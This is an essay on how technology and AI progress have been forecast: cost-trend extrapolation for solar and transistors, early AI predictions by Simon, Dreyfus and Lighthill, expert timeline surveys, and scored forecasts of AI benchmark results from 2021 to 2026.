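Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by forecasting from each possible past date, using only the six years of costs up to that date. This produced 6,391 forecasts for up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with distance about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because shocks tend to come in runs. For example, a year in which the cost falls unusually fast is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a number to the model to represent these runs and chose its value to fit the errors, so part of the final agreement is built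 in. But this one number matched the errors at nearly all twenty distances, which the fitting did not guarantee.

Allowing for runs makes the solar forecast less certain, raising the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from under 2% to about 5%. Farmer and Lafond also found that, beyond about eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the trend implied, though they had fewer records long enough to check this.

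The test made extrapolation look more accurate than it would have been in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full records showed no reliable improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone making forecasts in 1970 would not have known which to drop. Farmer and Lafond also had to use whatever records existed, and people are more likely to keep long records of products that succeed.

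Even so, the model supports Albright's explanation. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and shocks of 0.24. A forecaster who knew ten yearly changes of that kind and looked 33 years ahead, as Kahn and Wiener did, would expect the cost to fall about 15 million-fold, with a typical error of a factor of 26. Even if the fall were smaller by that factor, transistors would become more than 500,000 times cheaper. The forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the price and still be right that most businesses would own computers.

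Electric cookers have a drift of only −0.02 and shocks of 0.04. Over 33 years their cost should fall by about half, but a typical error could shrink that fall to little more than a tenth. A forecast that depended on cookers becoming much cheaper might well fail, even though the shocks are far smaller than for transistors. Computers were predictable because their trend was too steep for ordinary surprises to cancel.

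### Solar power as a check

The cost of solar power shows what can happen when forecasters depart from a trend. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams made these projections using the kind of computer models that guide international climate policy. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year.

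Over ten years, the cost falls by 23% at 2.6% a year and by 46% at 6%. At 15% it falls by 80%, so solar power in 2020 cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied. A forecaster who had applied the 10% a year at which panels had been getting cheaper since 1980 would have expected a fall of 65%, which was also too cautious but much closer than any of the 2,905 projections.

Way and colleagues blame limits that the modellers had built in. Many models set a minimum price for solar power, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. Others limited how quickly countries could install panels. The modellers added limits because without them the models tended to switch the world to the cheapest technology faster than anyone could build it. But they had little evidence for the particular limits they chose, and every limit made solar power look more expensive.

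Modellers call these figures projections to make clear that they are not forecasts, but governments have to base plans on something. Solar power is also a favourable case for extrapolation, and people often discuss it because its success surprised the experts. The same models did better for established fuels such as coal and gas. Experts also sometimes expect too much progress. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that for several decades were too low by a factor of about three.

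Way and colleagues used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles, rather than a plain trend over time. When they tested it on past solar prices, they gave it the true later production figures, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, since *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law, given the same kind of help, was only slightly more accurate than a trend over time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

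### When extrapolation fails

Extrapolation needs a trend, and most technologies do not have a useful one. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the great majority have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal costs about what it did 140 years ago, and capturing carbon dioxide from industrial plants has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. A forecaster who assumed that every new technology would become cheaper as solar power has would usually be wrong. An entirely new technology has no record, so extrapolation cannot predict its arrival.

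Trends can also end when the conditions behind them change, as Popper and the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) both warned. Suppose that, under Wright's law, cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production. If total production doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11% a year. Once the market fills up and a doubling takes ten years, cost falls by only about 2% a year, although producers still learn as much from each doubling. Other trends stop because customers will not pay for further improvement, as happened with the speed of airliners.

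Forecasters cannot easily tell from early data when a new technology's spread will slow. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the usual ways of fitting S-curves, which plot that spread. He notes that energy forecasters have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels.

Fast-moving technologies are harder to forecast precisely. Farmer and Lafond found that the size of the shocks rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. A technology improving at 0.5 a year would then have shocks of about 0.40. With only five yearly changes as data, a forecaster looking ten years ahead would expect a 148-fold fall in cost, with a typical error of a factor of 22. The forecaster could be fairly confident that the technology would become much cheaper, but the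 fall could easily be anywhere from sevenfold to 3,000-fold. Simple extrapolation is still a useful standard for judging human forecasters, including those who predict AI test scores, because anyone who claims special insight should at least be more accurate than that.

Finally, a trend describes only the quantity measured. Falling transistor prices were good evidence in 1967 that businesses would buy computers, but poor evidence of how those computers would affect jobs, newspapers or elections.

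## Artificial intelligence, 1957 to 1973: founders and critics who both misjudged it

In the 1950s, no one could tell from falling transistor prices what people would learn to program computers to do. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, told a conference banquet in Pittsburgh that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He then made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon had written the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Both were founders of artificial intelligence and had written some of its first programs.

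### Four predictions for 1967

All four predictions had failed by the deadline. The table gives the closest thing to a success that came later.

| Prediction | Closest success | Years after 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 40 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proves the Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 39 |
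| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | David Cope's program imitates Bach and others, 1980s and 1990s | 30 to 40 |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | None | – |

Only the chess prediction came true on a clear date. The program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had failed to solve for about sixty years, but it didn't discover the theorem, because a person had already thought of it. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem fits the prediction less well, because two mathematicians designed it and used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Programs that both chose and proved an important theorem came later than both, with no agreed date for the first.

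Whether the music prediction has come true depends on who counts as a critic. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, one by a living composer and one by Cope's program, and thought the program's piece was the one by Bach. But imitating Bach well enough to fool listeners is easier than writing something new that critics admire.

Psychologists began to describe the mind as an information processor, partly because of Simon and Newell, but few wrote their theories as programs. *Allen Newell* (1997), Simon's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, describes how Newell spent the following decades trying to overcome the limits of the early programs he wrote with Simon.

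### What they extrapolated from

Simon told his audience what programs could already do. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a manufacturer was using one to design small electric motors. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the list, along with Simon's warning that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

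The best-documented example was the Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell had written with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It tried to prove 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, and succeeded with 38. It had too many possible steps to try them all, so it used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose the ones that looked promising.

Before heuristics, Simon said, computers had handled only "well-structured" problems, such as factory schedules, which people could state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most of an executive's important decisions are not like that. If heuristics could find proofs without a known method, he thought, they could eventually handle those decisions too. In 1958 Simon, Newell and Shaw wrote that the theorem and music predictions required "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs, although they were predicting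 ten years ahead from a record of about two years.

### Why small problems misled them

If each step of a problem offers $b$ choices, there are $b^d$ possible sequences of $d$ steps. With three choices a step, a five-step problem has $3^5 = 243$ sequences. If a computer can check all of them in a minute, a 20-step problem will take it $3^{15}$ minutes, or about 27 years. A program can therefore solve short problems and still be useless on problems a few times as long.

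The chess program that Alex Bernstein wrote for an IBM computer in 1957 took about eight minutes to choose a move. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, but the program considered only seven in each position and looked four half-moves ahead (two by each player). It therefore examined $7^4 = 2{,}401$ final positions, about five a second. The table shows how long it would have needed to examine every legal move.

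| Half-moves ahead | Final positions | At 5 a second | On a computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 4 minutes | under a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 3.5 days | 0.3 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 12 years | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 14,000 years | 5 days |

A millionfold increase in speed lets the program look just under four half-moves further ahead. If computer speed doubles every two years, that increase takes forty years. Bernstein's program ignored most moves, which made it much faster, but it could never find a winning move among those it ignored.

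The growth was a severe obstacle, but programs could partly avoid it. A program can safely skip a line of play once it has found a reply that makes the line worse than one it already has. If it looks at the best moves first, it needs to examine only about three million of the 2.3 trillion positions in the last row. Deep Blue beat Kasparov using this method and special hardware that examined up to 200 million positions a second.

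### Dreyfus and the chess programs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was one of the first to compare the predictions with the results. RAND, a research organization where Newell had worked, hired Dreyfus as a consultant through his brother Stuart, an employee there (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) found that researchers in game playing, problem solving and translation had all succeeded early on simple tasks, expected more, and then stopped making progress.

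Dreyfus had plenty of evidence. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable system. One researcher predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. The chess program written by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner.

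Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. When a chess player says "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", he has become aware that part of the board looks interesting without checking the pieces one by one. He then works through the possible moves, a process Dreyfus called "counting out". Simon and his colleagues assumed that the noticing was also counting out, only fast and unconscious. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the player would switch to slow, conscious counting just when he had found the interesting piece.

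He then argued that explicit rules could not replace this kind of awareness. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but one day its allergy to goldenrod may matter. A program can't check every fact that might matter, but it will sometimes be wrong if it leaves any out. Language poses a similar problem, because each word's meaning depends on other words whose meanings are also uncertain. A program that had to settle each meaning before going on to the next could never settle the first.

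This was largely right as a criticism of the programs of the time, which worked with facts and rules that programmers had written out. For decades afterwards, nobody managed to write out enough of them to cover ordinary life. Dreyfus also saw that heuristics that helped with logic puzzles would not necessarily help with English prose.

But he also divided intelligent activities into four areas and concluded that one of them, which included translation, riddles and the recognition of distorted patterns, was "totally intractable" for any digital computer. He thought progress there would need an entirely different sort of machine. He admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, but dismissed this as hopelessly slow.

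Today's language models run on digital computers and can translate, answer riddles and recognize distorted patterns. They use neural networks, programs whose many simple units adjust their connections in response to examples, so nobody has to write out the relevant facts. They also avoid the circle of meanings by starting with a rough representation of every word and repeatedly revising them all together. Dreyfus overlooked the possibility that a machine built from exact steps could do inexact work. Neural networks support his view that intelligence does not consist of explicit rules, but the 1965 paper's claim about digital computers was wrong.

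Dreyfus's claim about chess failed sooner. He had written that no program could play "even amateur chess". In 1967 Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) finished a program called Mac Hack, which beat Dreyfus, a weak amateur. AI researchers repeated the story with delight. Seymour Papert, also at MIT, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties.

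Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965, which is true of his sentence about amateur chess. But elsewhere in the paper he wrote that people would always be able to win some games that machines could not, and that a heuristic program's limits would in the end be "a matter of principle". The game with Mac Hack showed that his evidence for those statements was already out of date, though it didn't refute them. Few people remember his more successful suggestion that a player who let a machine do the counting would be "a formidable opponent". For some years around 2000, teams of people and computers did play better than either alone.

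### Lighthill's report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Council published the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, which contains his survey and replies from specialists.

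Lighthill divided the research into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which he called building robots and which included chess programs. He thought the first two had made respectable progress but the third was failing. He thought the main general cause of disappointment was the "combinatorial explosion", the growth in possibilities that the chess table shows. Programs did well only when people had put in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

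He described the programs of 1972 accurately. The best chess programs played like county club players, and masters beat them easily. He admired a new program by Terry Winograd that used ordinary English to discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but expected its methods to fail on wider subjects, and they did. He also rightly doubted the scientists who had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000.

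Lighthill also predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split into separate fields, each closer to its own applications than to the others. This is roughly what happened. By the 1990s researchers in vision, speech and robotics had their own conferences and methods. He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so the later spread of neural networks through all these fields does not contradict his forecast.

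Lighthill underestimated machine learning. He thought machines could learn to recognize words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s banks were using programs trained on examples to read the amounts on cheques, and shops sold dictation software with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. A learning program doesn't have to search through every possible combination, because it can apply what it learned from some examples to similar ones. Lighthill had seen searching fail, and he assumed the alternative was for people to supply knowledge by hand.

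John McCarthy, who had named the field, replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He also objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main purpose, the study of problem solving itself, whether by people or machines. But he admitted that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates, which failed because the schemes did not work, and he wished they would express their hopes more cautiously.

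McCarthy himself had bet £250 on chess programs improving by 1978, but he lost when the chess master David Levy beat that year's best program, which was already far stronger than a club player. Much like Dreyfus, McCarthy had expected master-level play to require programs that recognized patterns and "chess ideas". Both were wrong, because the programs that reached that level in the following years relied mainly on faster and deeper searching.

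Lighthill wrote that his report was a personal view and contained no detailed recommendations. According to the introduction to a later edition, the report nevertheless caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

### A poll taken in 1972

Researchers who made public predictions may have been unusually optimistic. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, lists how many chose each answer.

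| Answer | Respondents | Share of the 63 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives almost the same numbers as percentages, but its figures add up to only 62, so they are probably also counts of people.

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Only 17 of the 63 respondents chose dates that had clearly proved too early by the 1990s. Another 20 chose fifty years, and whether they were too early depends on what counts as adult human intelligence, which people still argue about. The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

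AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that Michie said little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The answer options were also crude, since someone who expected to wait 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Even so, most respondents made much more cautious predictions than those in the 1957 speech, and they did so in the same year that Lighthill was collecting wild predictions from individual scientists.

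### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Many people believe that experts always expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. The usual evidence for this is a 2012 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 dated predictions, taken from a collection of public statements going back to 1950. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and both resembled the predictions that had already failed.

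"More than a third" is a notable cluster, but it is far from "always". A more serious problem is that Armstrong and Sotala could only collect public predictions, and someone who expects nothing for a century has little reason to make one. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the collection contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980, while Michie's poll has 63 answers. The collection counted the poll as a single prediction. If it had counted each answer separately, most early experts would have been on record as expecting to wait at least fifty years.

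Later polls vary too much to fit the rule. Müller and Bostrom report that, of 123 people polled at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% said it would take more than fifty years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040. Among the most-cited AI researchers in the sample, the median was 2050. Only 31% of those invited replied, and many of them had attended a conference on building human-level AI. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, notes that the participants in most such surveys were either mostly not AI scientists or mostly enthusiasts for the subject.

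A series of larger surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues avoids some of this by asking thousands of people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models drafted and people checked, calls the 2023 survey the most recent large survey of experts. In that survey, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The expected wait shrank from 38 years to 24 in one year. If experts always predicted the same wait, the date would have moved one year later.

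The 2047 figure is not very reliable either. The same researchers who gave that date for machines outperforming people at every task put the full automation of all work at 2116, down from 2164, although such machines could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The respondents also answered in 2023, before seeing any of the models now in use. Unlike forecasts of AI test scores a year ahead, these surveys cannot yet be checked against outcomes.

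Within ten years, the first chess programs did look primitive beside Mac Hack, but Simon and Newell had expected a program to be world champion by then. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after Simon's speech, about the length of a career. Researchers in the 1950s thought useful machine translation was close, but it took about fifty years. Programs that could converse on almost any subject reached the public only in 2022.

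## Forecasts of AI test scores, 2021 to 2026

A forecast of next year's AI score on a fixed test takes only a year to check, unlike a forecast of human-level AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to collect such forecasts. Several other groups have since collected similar ones, so there are now five years of scored forecasts about AI.

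### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt held the contest on Hypermind, a website that pays its forecasters for accuracy. He asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether programs could recognize actions in short videos, and the fourth tested whether they could recognize objects in pictures altered to fool them.

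The best score on MATH in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on videos, but somewhat slower on altered pictures.

Forecasters had to spread their probabilities over all the possible scores, so their answers also show how sure they were. They gave almost no chance to scores as high as those AI reached on MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may explain part of this. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast, with no limit on the range, from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026.

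The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google published on the day of the deadline. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. They couldn't have known when the result would be published, but they could have allowed for a jump, since the best score on an older language test, LAMBADA, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. When a new test has only one or two results, all low, forecasters have no trend to extend and so have reason to give a very wide range.

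Steinhardt had thought at the time the forecasters expected too much, especially when they predicted just over 50% on MATH for 2025. He later suspected that most AI researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, but he couldn't check because hardly any had written down a prediction. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons.

This time the best scores were 69.6% on MATH, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's range, and 86.4% on MMLU, somewhat above the middle of his range. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well as Steinhardt. The Hypermind forecasters got MATH roughly right but again put MMLU far too low. Their middle estimate for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%.

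He also checked his reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. The rules also affected the answer, because they excluded systems that used a calculator or ran programs. Within weeks of the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running programs.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts across many subjects. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts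 on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Four of these concerned what AI systems could do. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
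| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But these four questions are weak evidence about which group forecasts AI better, because all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all of them. Some of the experts' lead may also have come from hearing about new results sooner. In their first answers, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering.

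The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Both groups underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in machines that companies had to build and pay for, so they were not timid about new technology in general.

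Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On AI tests, however, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

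### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers what would happen by the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the correct answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

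| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
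| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the program the AI starts with, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The revenue rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

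These forecasters were much more accurate about test scores than the Hypermind forecasters were in 2022. Their ranges were about as wide as they should have been, except for revenue. But only about 40% of respondents gave a usable range, and those respondents may have been more careful than the rest.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. In December 2024, while people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, against a previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that this earlier median was about 30 points below the final result, while the median of people who answered after the announcement was about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was closer than either group's. The 24% score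 came from OpenAI's own testing, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

On Cybench, a hacking test, some respondents thought the tasks sounded hard and did not extrapolate from the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents assumed that companies would work hard on such a popular test until scores levelled off near 90%.

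Faulty problems may have held the SWE-bench scores down, though Epoch AI doubted it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones its models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that had not seen the expected answers during training could therefore hardly score above 84%, so the forecast of 88% may have been too high for a reason unrelated to AI's ability.

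### Better forecasters or different ones

Different people made the earlier and later forecasts, so the improvement between 2022 and 2025 does not show that forecasters learned from their mistakes. Hypermind and the tournament drew on people with good records of forecasting politics and world events. AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and on X. Of its respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who expect fast progress will do well in a year when progress is fast, whether or not they are good forecasters.

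One comparison within the survey counts against this. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the research benchmarks than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. But nearly everyone in the survey expected these machines by 2040, so it included too few real doubters for a proper test.

The questions had probably also become easier to answer. In 2021 forecasters had almost no past MATH scores to go on, but by the end of 2024 they had seen many benchmarks go from low scores to saturation in a year or two. Only a group that answered similar questions every year could show whether people get better at forecasting. Hypermind's forecasters are the closest to such a group, and they were badly wrong about MMLU twice in a row.

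### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts disagree a great deal, and that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

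In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, this is a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

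A reader commented under that article that luck could explain part of the result. The test set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average will still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The organizers also replace the problems regularly, and the forecast concerned the best score by any model on any set, so a single lucky result would be enough. The experts' forecast was probably too low, but by less than the four years suggest.

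The panel answered another survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was about time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The longest horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which measures these horizons, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

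The experts' near-term and long-term forecasts fit together poorly. A rise in the horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, which would mean that each doubling from January 2027 took two and a half to three years. The superforecasters chose 2028, which requires a much milder slowdown. Medians of separate questions need not describe any one person's view, and some experts may have had reasons to expect a sudden slowdown. Still, many seem to have extrapolated the trend for the near date but not for the later one.

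Panel members have come to expect more from AI. They rated its likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Experts who had also answered nine months earlier raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

Forecasters also depend on very few sources of data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time horizon work. If METR's tasks are unusual, everyone who extends its trend will make the same error, so their agreement will be little evidence that they are right.

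### FrontierMath Tier 4 and other forecasts for 2026

Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, called Tier 4, to FrontierMath in the summer of 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

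The two scores are for slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The accurate forecast of 40% for 2025 was therefore for the uncorrected version.

Tier 4 also shows why scores are hard to forecast in the middle of their range. Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, in which the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a score $p$, rises at a steady rate. For Tier 4 it rose from −2.9 to 3.7 in fourteen months, or about 0.47 a month. At that rate, a score takes less than six months to go from 20% to 80%. A forecaster who knew the rate but expected the rise three months too late would predict 50% when the true score was 81%. Near the top of the curve, the same mistake would produce an error of only a few points.

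An average over many tests moves more steadily than the score on a single test. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, published forecasts for the end of 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several dozen benchmarks, to rise from 154 to 169. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 167. She gave no separate number for Tier 4 and said only that it would be whatever the index implied.

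Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. She scored them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several AI systems had scored perfectly at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about fifty hours. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. She counted this as meeting the spirit of one of the harder tasks, which was to write a paper good enough for a top journal. She was unsure whether an AI could yet organize a child's birthday party, but certain that none could organize a wedding.

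Cotra concluded that AI was passing these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. That figure is an impression, and she relied on two AI models for much of the scoring. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about one of the five hard tasks by December, so one success by August is only slight evidence that she was too cautious. A new AI Digest survey, announced in January in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, will allow a fuller comparison once the year is over.

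### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some people predicted far more than happened. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did.

The most detailed forecast of fast progress was the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario of April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at the leading company by early 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but that the scenario's timing was close to the lead author's median estimate when they began writing.

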